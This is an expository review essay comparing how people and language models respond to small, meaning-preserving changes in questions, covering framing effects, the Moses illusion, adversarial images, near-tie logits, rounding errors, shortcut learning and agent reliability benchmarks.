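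Some changes convey more than others. An extra space at the end of a prompt conveys nothing, and a reader wouldn't see it. Misspellings suggest that the writer is in a hurry or using a second language, a hesitant tone suggests doubt, and an added fact may bear on the task itself. Apart from the added fact, this is mostly information about the writer, not the question. It can justify a different style of answer, such as simpler words for someone who is struggling with the language, but rarely a different answer to a sum. An exception is a patient whose messages suddenly become garbled, who may be having a stroke. Romanou and colleagues had people check that their changes didn't alter the correct answers. That is a good test for exam questions, but not for open requests that have no single correct answer.

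If models were mainly responding to what a change conveys, meaningful changes should affect them more than meaningless ones. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compared polite, toxic and random alterations to prompts. In six of seven models, the random ones lowered accuracy more than the mildly toxic ones did. The relative loss from random alterations ranged from 7 percent for GPT-5-nano to 36 percent for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Random text might also suggest to a human reader that something is wrong, but most of this loss looks like plain disruption. Grice's principle, which can excuse a model for subtracting the kiwis, does much less to excuse errors caused by random text.

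### Framing and question wording

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what became the standard example of a framing effect. People choose between two programmes for fighting a disease, and many prefer a different programme when the same results are described as deaths instead of lives saved. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general finding that logically equivalent descriptions can reverse a preference. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave a problem of this kind to three language models, and all three also switched programmes, although an updated model did not.

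*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) measured a similar effect. People rated a medicine's effectiveness at 5.2 on a seven-point scale when the description was positive and 4.6 when an equivalent description was negative. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 positive trials and 4 in all 11 negative ones. Its 1-point shift was larger than the 0.6-point shift in people, but the difference may not mean much because ChatGPT gave only whole numbers.

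A defender of human consistency can reply that a frame carries information. A person who describes a medicine by its successes seems to be recommending it, and it is reasonable to take that into account. The same reply applies to some of the wording effects that survey researchers have documented. For instance, people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, and "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" is obviously a leading question.

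At least one meaningless change, reordering the options, does sway people. In written surveys, people favour the options at the top of the list, although an option's position gives them no information about their own opinion.

Knowing a subject may not protect people from framing effects either. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 judgments on whether claims were true. Framing, such as an emotional or authoritative tone, affected how often people accepted false claims, but it had no reliable effect on true ones. The effect appeared among people who said they knew the topic well and not among those who didn't. It only just reached statistical significance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

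### Moses and the ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. In Erickson and Mattson's original study of this illusion, people gave such answers to 52.3 percent of the distorted questions, although they had the relevant knowledge and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable.

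One Gricean explanation is that people notice the mistake and politely overlook it. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by adding an option for questions that can't be answered, so that people could get the question right without being uncooperative. In their first experiment, 98 students still fell for 49 percent of the distorted questions. In the second, 200 people online fell for about half, even when the researchers counted only questions for which people could later supply the correct name. Money helped a little in the third experiment, where students who could earn up to €12 fell for 40 percent of the distorted questions and those with nothing to gain fell for 48 percent. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that politeness doesn't explain the illusion.

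In the Moses illusion, people miss a change that alters the answer, whereas models often react to changes that don't. But readers who match a question only roughly to what they know will overlook Moses in place of Noah for the same reason they overlook a missing "of". If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears, because Nixon doesn't fit the story even roughly. So people are sometimes steady under small changes because they don't notice them, which can also make them miss a change that matters in a contract or a prescription. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite a finding that people fall for the illusion less when the text is harder to process, so the form of a question can affect people's answers even when its words stay the same.

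Models at first did worse than people on such questions, then much better. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, had assistants write 50 new ones, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. People spotted the false assumption 26 percent of the time. A late version of GPT-3 did so 18 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 88 percent of the time. Attending closely to each word helps a model here, but it may also make the model more vulnerable to words that don't matter.

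### Soup, stoves and paintings

Irrelevant details in arithmetic problems also distract some people. Shi and colleagues cite one study of how such details disturb inattentive children and another of how they intrude on the working memory of poor problem solvers. But the argument against graceful degradation compares AI with competent adults, and neither group represents them well. The studies therefore don't show how many adults would subtract the kiwis.

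Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, directly compared people and models on everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios and asked them to choose the more likely of two endings. In one scenario, the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. The correct ending is that the soup gets warmer, and people and models do well on this. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct ending is that it gets colder, and people and models often get this wrong.

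That change alters the correct answer, but others in the study don't. Suppose a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, and the answer is the same if we replace the painting with Chicago. People were right 58 percent of the time about nearby things such as paintings and 64 percent of the time about distant ones such as cities. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the true gap could be small, but models also did worse with nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where they don't use compass directions, while a city makes them think of a map.

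When a second group of 70 people saw questions again that they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some justified them, so these weren't just lapses of attention. Overall, people averaged 71 percent, GPT-5.2 averaged 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90 percent. The pattern of human errors was closest to that of a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, which averaged 61 percent.

Some of the human errors may be reasonable guesses about what the writer meant. If a story about soup mentions that Ali turned on the stove, a reader might assume the soup was about to go on it. The study's instructions asked only for the more likely ending, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. They conclude that people, like models, respond to the whole content of a problem and not just to its abstract structure. If they are right, anyone who assumes that people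 reason from structure alone is judging models by a standard that people don't meet.

### Altered images

Researchers have also tested whether people can see anything in the images that fool neural networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, they were right 74 percent of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

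Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that the second figure is easy to misread because a person counted as agreeing with the network after matching it on just two of the 48 images. Average agreement was about 10 percent, against 2 percent by chance. They then ran their own experiment using only labels that suited the image. For example, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that the network labeled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was only 28.5 percent, against 25 percent by chance. People in the earlier experiment had apparently been ruling out labels that plainly didn't fit, rather than recognizing the object the network had named.

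Those patterns were never ordinary pictures, so they are weak evidence about small changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues came closer to the original puzzle in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two copies of the same photograph, side by side and with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as something else. At the lowest setting, no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

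The changes affect people and networks in the same direction, but the effect on people is tiny. In 52 percent of cases, people chose the copy that the networks' responses predicted. The study had nearly 400 participants, enough to distinguish this from chance. A network not used to design the changes made the predicted choice 85.3 percent of the time. People also made few errors when classifying a single altered picture.

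### Giving people and models the same rewording

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closest to the test the argument needs. It gave five models and ten professional annotators the same set of differently worded instructions for grading text, such as the two about comprehensibility. The annotators graded 650 items. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. When the instructions stayed the same, the models' kappa was 0.89. Across different wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's results table, although the text gives 0.24. The annotators' kappa was 0.80.

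That looks like a large difference, but the human figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it as "normalized to 0–1" without explaining how. If this only means that the figure isn't a percentage, 0.80 is an ordinary kappa. But kappa can run from −1 to 1, and if the researchers converted that range to 0–1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which would still be above the models' average. A high human figure is plausible, since the paper also cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement only from 0.81 to 0.72.

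The gap also depends on the task. Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 when judging whether answers were faithful to the evidence, and GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 on correctness, so both were steadier than the annotators' overall average. On open-ended grading from 1 to 10, the models averaged 0.28. The paper doesn't break down the human results by task, so we can't tell whether people would also have struggled with open-ended grading.

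Most of the models are fairly old. The paper argues that newer ones have the same problem, but its evidence is how often GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed with each other, not how consistent GPT-5.1 was across different wordings. JudgeSense, which included newer models and corrected for chance, found only small effects on most tasks.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, asked whether models are sensitive to the same changes as people. They altered questions from Pew Research Center surveys in five ways known to sway people, including leading wording and a reversed list of options. They also misspelled words in three ways, as in "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser". Nine models answered each version of each question 50 times.

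No model showed all five human biases, and some models' answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's. All nine models also changed their answers when the questions contained misspellings. The researchers averaged the changes over many questions, counting shifts towards and away from particular options with opposite signs, so random changes would have cancelled out. A significant result means that the misspellings pushed the answers in a consistent direction.

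Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. The chat models responded less than their base versions to the wordings that sway people, and more to the misspellings. The misspellings had a larger effect on the chat version in 23 of 29 comparisons.

The models in this study, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are now very old. Tjuatja and colleagues also didn't give the misspelled questions to people, so the human side of the comparison relies on earlier research. But the study suggests that the models were more sensitive than human respondents and also reacted in a different way.

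### What a fair comparison requires

All these comparisons assume that people and models are taking the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that they often aren't. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies seem to know that things fall, because in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

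Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. The first is to give the machine human limits. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image networks, the changes needed to fool the networks became visible to people, and some fooled people too. For text, this could mean removing extra spaces from a prompt before the model receives it, since a reader would hardly notice them. If the errors then disappear, they reflect how the text reached the model more than how well the model understood the question.

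The second is to test people under the machine's limits. Many benchmarks make a model answer with a single letter, sometimes without any working. People might seem less consistent if they had to answer as quickly, without rereading. Zhou and Firestone did this by restricting people to the network's labels, and Dujmović and colleagues showed in their reply how much the result can depend on which labels the researchers offer.

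The third approach is to adapt the task to people and networks separately. Earlier work had found that people's recognition of an object collapses when a patch of the picture becomes slightly too small, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. But those patches had been chosen to suit people. When patches were chosen to suit the network, its accuracy collapsed too. The same network looked graceful in one test and brittle in the other, so we should be careful about judging how it degrades from a single test.

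*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. Hagendorff and colleagues' results illustrate the distinction. The late version of GPT-3 spotted 18 percent of the invalid assumptions in their questions, and 54 percent when told to think carefully and check each question for them. The model had much of the relevant knowledge but wasn't using it, and people's failures on the Moses question look similar.

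Reliability depends on performance, and Firestone's argument is mainly about whether machines are like minds. But competence still matters for deciding what to do about a failure. Cleaning up the prompt or adding a reminder may be enough if the model is capable of answering correctly, but won't help otherwise.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability. The claim that people "aren't brittle" is a clear example.

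### A standard that people can meet

People do not ignore every trivial change, since even the order of a list can affect their answers. But the evidence supports the claim that people usually change their answers less than models do when both face the same harmless change. The difference is very large for images and probably substantial for grading text, at least with the models that *Prompt Lottery* tested. It is much less clear in everyday reasoning, because many of the same things cause errors in both people and models.

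People's sensitivities are also easier to predict. A survey designer who knows that people favour the top of a list can vary the order. Earlier research found that people with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues did not find this pattern in models. *Prompt Lottery* looked for similar predictors in model judges and found little. Similarity in meaning between two instructions did not predict how stable the scores were, although the instructions varied little in meaning, which limited the test. No style of instruction, such as a formal tone or an opening that casts the model as an expert, reliably made different models agree.

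Premise 1 of the argument against graceful degradation is that the changes are trivial. A change that leaves the correct answer the same may still not be trivial. A better test is whether a competent person, under similar conditions, would usually give the same answer to both versions. Ordinary typing errors and careful paraphrases probably pass this test, though researchers have more often assumed this than checked it. Leading questions fail it, and distractors that look like clues may too. A model that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" would still be failing on a trivial change. Before saying the same of a model that subtracts the small kiwis, we would have to see how many people also subtract them.

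## Why can a change without meaning alter the output?

Suppose a customer writes "Please stop my subscription for now" to a company's automated assistant, which must either cancel or pause the subscription. Another customer sends the same message but types "subscribtion". The typo changes the tokens, which changes the network's internal state and therefore the probability of each possible reply. Usually the assistant still does the same thing, because the effect shrinks as it passes through the network or is too small to change the assistant's choice.

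### From letters to internal states

"Subscription" is probably a single token, while "subscribtion" might become three, such as "sub", "scri" and "btion". The network looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's vector ends up reflecting the whole message. The network uses this vector, called the hidden state, to compute the probability of each possible next token.

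Some of this processing can correct the altered input. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on other tokens, that seem to recognize and fix misspelled words using the wider context. It is unclear how much models depend on these heads, because disabling them did not consistently hurt performance more than disabling random ones. Zheng and colleagues, whose models coped well with oddly split words, traced that ability to instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to follow requests. The ability also varies widely between languages, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) concludes that it isn't simply a result of a model being stronger.

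Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied the part of the change that survives. Let *h₀* and *h₁* be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and π(*y* | *h*) the probability of the correct next token *y*. When the two states are close,

log π(*y* | *h₁*) − log π(*y* | *h₀*) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | *h₀*) · (*h₁* − *h₀*)

The gradient, ∇log π, measures how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. The difference in log probability between two hidden states is therefore at most roughly the length of the gradient times the distance between them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between differently formatted versions of the same question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image network, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language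 models spread apart prompts with the same meaning when they should cluster them.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scaled every vector for the image network to length 1, and two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so some of the growth may only mean that the vectors got longer. A high upper limit on the change in probability also doesn't mean that the probability changes much. In a more convincing test, the researchers forced the two versions into the same hidden state at one layer, which reduced sensitivity. In one of the models, typing errors moved the hidden state most, stray spaces and punctuation moved it less, and synonyms moved it least. Brittlebench found a similar order in accuracy losses, where typing errors generally reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. However, Liu and Chu tested only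 models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### When two answers are nearly tied

The network turns the hidden state into a score for each token, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If "cancel" and "pause" are the only real candidates, the probability of "cancel" depends on the margin *m*, its logit minus that of "pause":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

Suppose that the typing error lowers the margin by 0.2 in each of three messages.

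| Message | Margin before and after | Probability of "cancel" before and after | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please stop my subscription for now" | 0.1 → −0.1 | 52.5% → 47.5% | Switches to "pause" |
| "Please stop my subscription" | 1.0 → 0.8 | 73.1% → 69.0% | Stays "cancel" |
| "Please end my subscription for good" | 3.0 → 2.8 | 95.3% → 94.3% | Stays "cancel" |

The internal disturbance is the same size each time, but only the first answer flips. Probabilities also move most in the middle of the range, because the slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when *p* is 99 percent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern in the tiny numerical variations between runs, which mattered for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and were negligible near 0 and 1.

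A change to the input can flip a model's answer only if that answer's lead over the runner-up is smaller than the shift the change causes. Some of these flips turn wrong answers into right ones, which keeps the net loss in accuracy small. If near ties explain the failures, we should therefore expect scattered flips rather than a collapse in accuracy.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* confirms that flips are most common when a model's two most probable options are close in probability. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers by the gap between those two options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest rate of flips from right to wrong. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B chose the correct answer, 300, when the question was missing a few French accent marks, but chose a different option when one more was missing,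 although the numbers were the same.

If near ties cause most flips, a model's uncertainty should predict them. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested this on a model that answers questions about medical images. Even after extra training had made its answers more consistent, the model changed 13 percent of them when the questions were rephrased. The test measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's output. In about 82 percent of pairs made up of one question that flipped and one that didn't, entropy was higher for the one that flipped. Setting aside the fifth of the questions on which the model was most uncertain lowered the error rate from 8.6 to 3.3 percent and the flip rate from 12.1 to 5.7 percent.

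This is good evidence for the warning claim, at least in one specialized model. But altering the input can also make the warning less reliable. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, when Qwen3-14B was about 46 percent confident, it was right 51 percent of the time on the original French questions but only 34 percent of the time on the more heavily altered ones.

More training should widen the margins on questions that a model already handles well, so flips on any fixed test should become rarer. Flips are unlikely to disappear, because people will also give a better model harder questions, and some requests are ambiguous even to people. For example, a clerk could read "Stop my subscription for now" as a request to pause or to cancel.

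### How one token changes the rest

A near tie can flip even if the prompt stays the same. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that rounding errors can cause this. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can't store any value between 1 and about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total, 1.0043, rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. The order of additions depends on the number and type of chips and on how many requests the software processes together.

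In one example, the most probable next word was "know" at 49.75 percent, followed by "have" at 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, with different settings, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The chosen word becomes part of the text the network has to continue, so the two answers diverge from there. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists the inability to change text already written among the weaknesses of language models. If the assistant's first word is "Pausing", the rest of the reply will probably explain how to resume the subscription.

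Long reasoning gives a small disturbance many chances to change the output. If a solution passes through 20 near ties and a disturbance has a 5 percent chance of flipping each one, at least one will flip 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model in a 16-bit number format at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared in a more precise 32-bit format. Two models that weren't trained for reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems in the 16-bit format.

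Most of these forks are harmless, since a solution that begins "I know" can reach the same result as one that begins "I have". A model can't erase an earlier mistake, but it can correct it in later text. Rounding also has no tendency to favour wrong answers, so the variation shouldn't lower accuracy on average. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point. A change of wording should therefore alter the exact text of almost any long answer, but that alone is little evidence of how often the final result will be wrong.

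### Rare text and likely text

Near ties explain how a small shift flips an answer. They don't explain why typing errors lower average accuracy, which requires more answers to flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that models trained mainly to predict internet text should do better when a task, its input and its correct output are all common, even if the correct answer doesn't depend on probability.

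In tests with a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was probable and 53 percent when it was improbable.

A typing error or a paraphrase, however, changes the input but not the correct output, and the input's probability mattered less than the output's. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the cipher, its accuracy fell from 21 percent for probable inputs to 11 percent for improbable ones. So the theory does predict some sensitivity to wording, with accuracy falling gradually as the text becomes rarer, but its most dramatic results concern the probability of the output.

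GPT-4 tried to decode a message in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, a shift much rarer online than 13. The message meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is a fluent sentence, so its wording doesn't warn a reader that anything went wrong.

More data should help by making fewer phrasings rare, but some text will always be less probable than other text. In the follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 was much better at rare tasks than earlier models. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Both models are old now, so these results don't show how large the effect is in current ones.

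### True statements in unfamiliar form

A model's internal record of what is true may also depend on familiar phrasing. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models true and false statements and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to distinguish the two using the models' internal vectors. On simple statements about topics like cities and animals, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96 percent of the time.

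The researchers then added typing errors and punctuation, or rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the tokens low probability. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so quirks of the old probes can't explain the results. True and false statements became harder to separate, roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. This happened even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A loss proportional to the disturbance is much closer to a gradual decline than to the collapse that Haller and colleagues describe.

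The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives a slope of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another for the same model, benchmark and type of probe. Familiarity also doesn't fully explain the effect, because translation into French and Spanish reduced separation more than typing errors did, yet the translations didn't noticeably raise perplexity.

The study also doesn't establish that weaker separation causes wrong answers. The probe reads only the vector at a statement's last token, and altering the statement might move the relevant information to another position, where the model could still use it. To show a causal link, researchers would have to restore the separation and check whether the answers improve.

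The results conflict on whether larger models are steadier. The probes showed the steepest decline in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost none in the small Gemma 3 4B. But when the models were asked directly whether a statement was true, the larger ones were slightly steadier. Haller and colleagues found that models were not reliably steadier on topics with more familiar text (lower perplexity), and they suggest that adding training data may not be enough. However, a topic can have low perplexity because people write about it in plain language, so perplexity is weak evidence of how much text about it was in the training data.

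### Facts that a question fails to retrieve

A model may store a fact but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Google researchers, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text before it in the article. It counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, one direction asks where the band Oasis played its first show, and the other asks which band played its first show at that club.

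The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. The study found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions, so it gives no evidence that small changes to a question often cause such failures.

Recall varied with the direction of the question and the rarity of the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when it reversed the order. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 percent of stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. Neither result concerns a change that preserves meaning, because asking for the band instead of the club calls for a different answer, and the most and least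 visited pages supply different facts. The comparison of wordings measured overall performance, however, and might have missed facts that became easier to recall if as many others became harder.

Failures to retrieve stored facts should be scattered and occur mostly with obscure facts. Making a model larger mostly fixes failures to store facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85 to 23 percent, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. When models built for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

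### Shortcuts in the training data

Shortcut learning happens when a network learns a cue that usually accompanies the right answer during training but doesn't determine it. Extra details in school problems, like the small kiwis, may have been such a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less noticeable cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. In one example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same parts of speech in the same order as "Where is Paris located?"

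To test the idea in a controlled setting, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For instance, one pattern always linked places to their countries, and another linked works to their genres. The 13-billion-parameter model was 94 percent accurate on facts in their usual pattern, but only 40 percent accurate when the pattern came from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed its accuracy as long as the usual pattern stayed. The smaller versions behaved much the same.

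This shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary text, where a subject appears in many sentence patterns. The nonsense example was also atypical, since random words in the usual pattern led to the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in finished models. GPT-4o's accuracy on one task fell from 69 to 36 percent when they moved from "in-domain" to "cross-domain" prompts with synonyms. But they had sorted the prompts by whether the model answered the original version correctly, and a model will do worse on reworded versions of prompts it failed, whatever the reason for the failure. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model was trained on the data in question.

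Shortcuts fit the classic picture of brittleness better than the other causes so far. A model that relies on a shortcut can be steady under any change that leaves the cue alone, then fail abruptly when the cue no longer goes with the right answer. More data of the same kind would only strengthen that reliance. Shaib and colleagues recommend data that pairs the same subjects with many sentence patterns, which should weaken it.

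### Are adversarial inputs bugs or features?

Researchers once tended to see adversarial images as the result of flaws in a network, such as accidents of its training sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the images exploit real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature *f* as a number that a network can compute from an image *x*, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

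E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if this stays true when an adversary adds the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust to small changes in the input. To show that non-robust features carry real information, researchers altered images imperceptibly until a network misclassified them, then relabelled them to match the mistake. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled images well. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs. If different networks learn the same patterns, that would also explain why an alteration that fools one often fools another.

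The result doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, had built adversarial examples that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "useful", arguing that a truly useful pattern should also help a network learn good representations on its own. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that the patterns may be artefacts of how networks process images. Lens flare is an artefact in this sense, because it isn't part of the scene but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the light was.

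On any of these views, a deliberate search can find a change that causes a sudden collapse, when ordinary noise of the same size would not. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixels with equal weight. Changing every pixel by one small step in the same direction changes the total by 10,000 steps, while changing each in a random direction typically changes the total by about 100 steps, the square root of 10,000.

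The views differ on the remedy. If the failures come from blind spots in one set of weights, retraining the network should move or remove them, and a second network could catch many of the errors. If they come from real patterns in the data, a network retrained on the same data will learn those patterns again, and more of that data will only make it better at using them. The sentence patterns in Shaib and colleagues' experiment are a simple example in language. They predicted the right answers throughout training, so only examples that broke the link could have taught the model not to rely on them.

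## Do the failures shrink as models get stronger, reason longer or are trained against them?

Stronger models should flip between nearly tied answers less often, but failures that come from shortcuts in the training data may not become less common. Giving the same altered tasks to several generations of models can show whether the failures are shrinking.

### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times as first written. It then faced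 three changed conditions: five paraphrases of the instructions, different names and data formats in its tools, and random tool failures with a probability of 20 percent.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over these 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

That overall score is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, however, because rewording counts for only a ninth of it. The score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is the average of three ratios, one for each changed condition. If a model kept 80 percent of its accuracy when the prompts were reworded and its successor kept 95 percent, that large improvement would raise the overall score by less than 0.02 (0.15 / 9). Agents also lose consistency points for taking the same actions in a different order or using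 varying amounts of computing, which a customer may not mind.

The separate results are more useful. Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or changed their format. Scores varied much more between models when instructions were reworded. Many models still lost accuracy, though the latest ones generally improved modestly. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but not with reworded instructions. The difference may arise because a failed tool call usually produces an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas nothing alerts an agent that it has misread an instruction.

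The size of the improvement is hard to judge. On τ-bench, a single task changes accuracy by almost four points, so some of the differences between models may be chance. On GAIA, robustness was not systematically related to task difficulty, which fits scattered failures well within a model's competence better than a collapse at its limits.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer agents give better warning of their failures. Their confidence ratings match their average success rates noticeably better than older agents' ratings did. The ratings also became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. An operator can therefore rely more on newer agents' ratings to estimate how often they will fail, but on open-ended tasks the ratings are no better than before for choosing which answers to check.

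Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The measure may also contribute to this result, since a model that consistently fails a task also scores as consistent.

### Easy questions in families of four

Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, gives newer models much easier tasks. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

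The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k from a single task to a family of tasks. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. If each variant gets four attempts, as the name suggests, a model that gets one of the 16 answers wrong fails the family.

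Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent. All five scored 100 percent on family pass@4, which measures succeeding at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would pass only about 61 percent of families. The top five models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in a minority of families, leaving most of the easy questions without errors.

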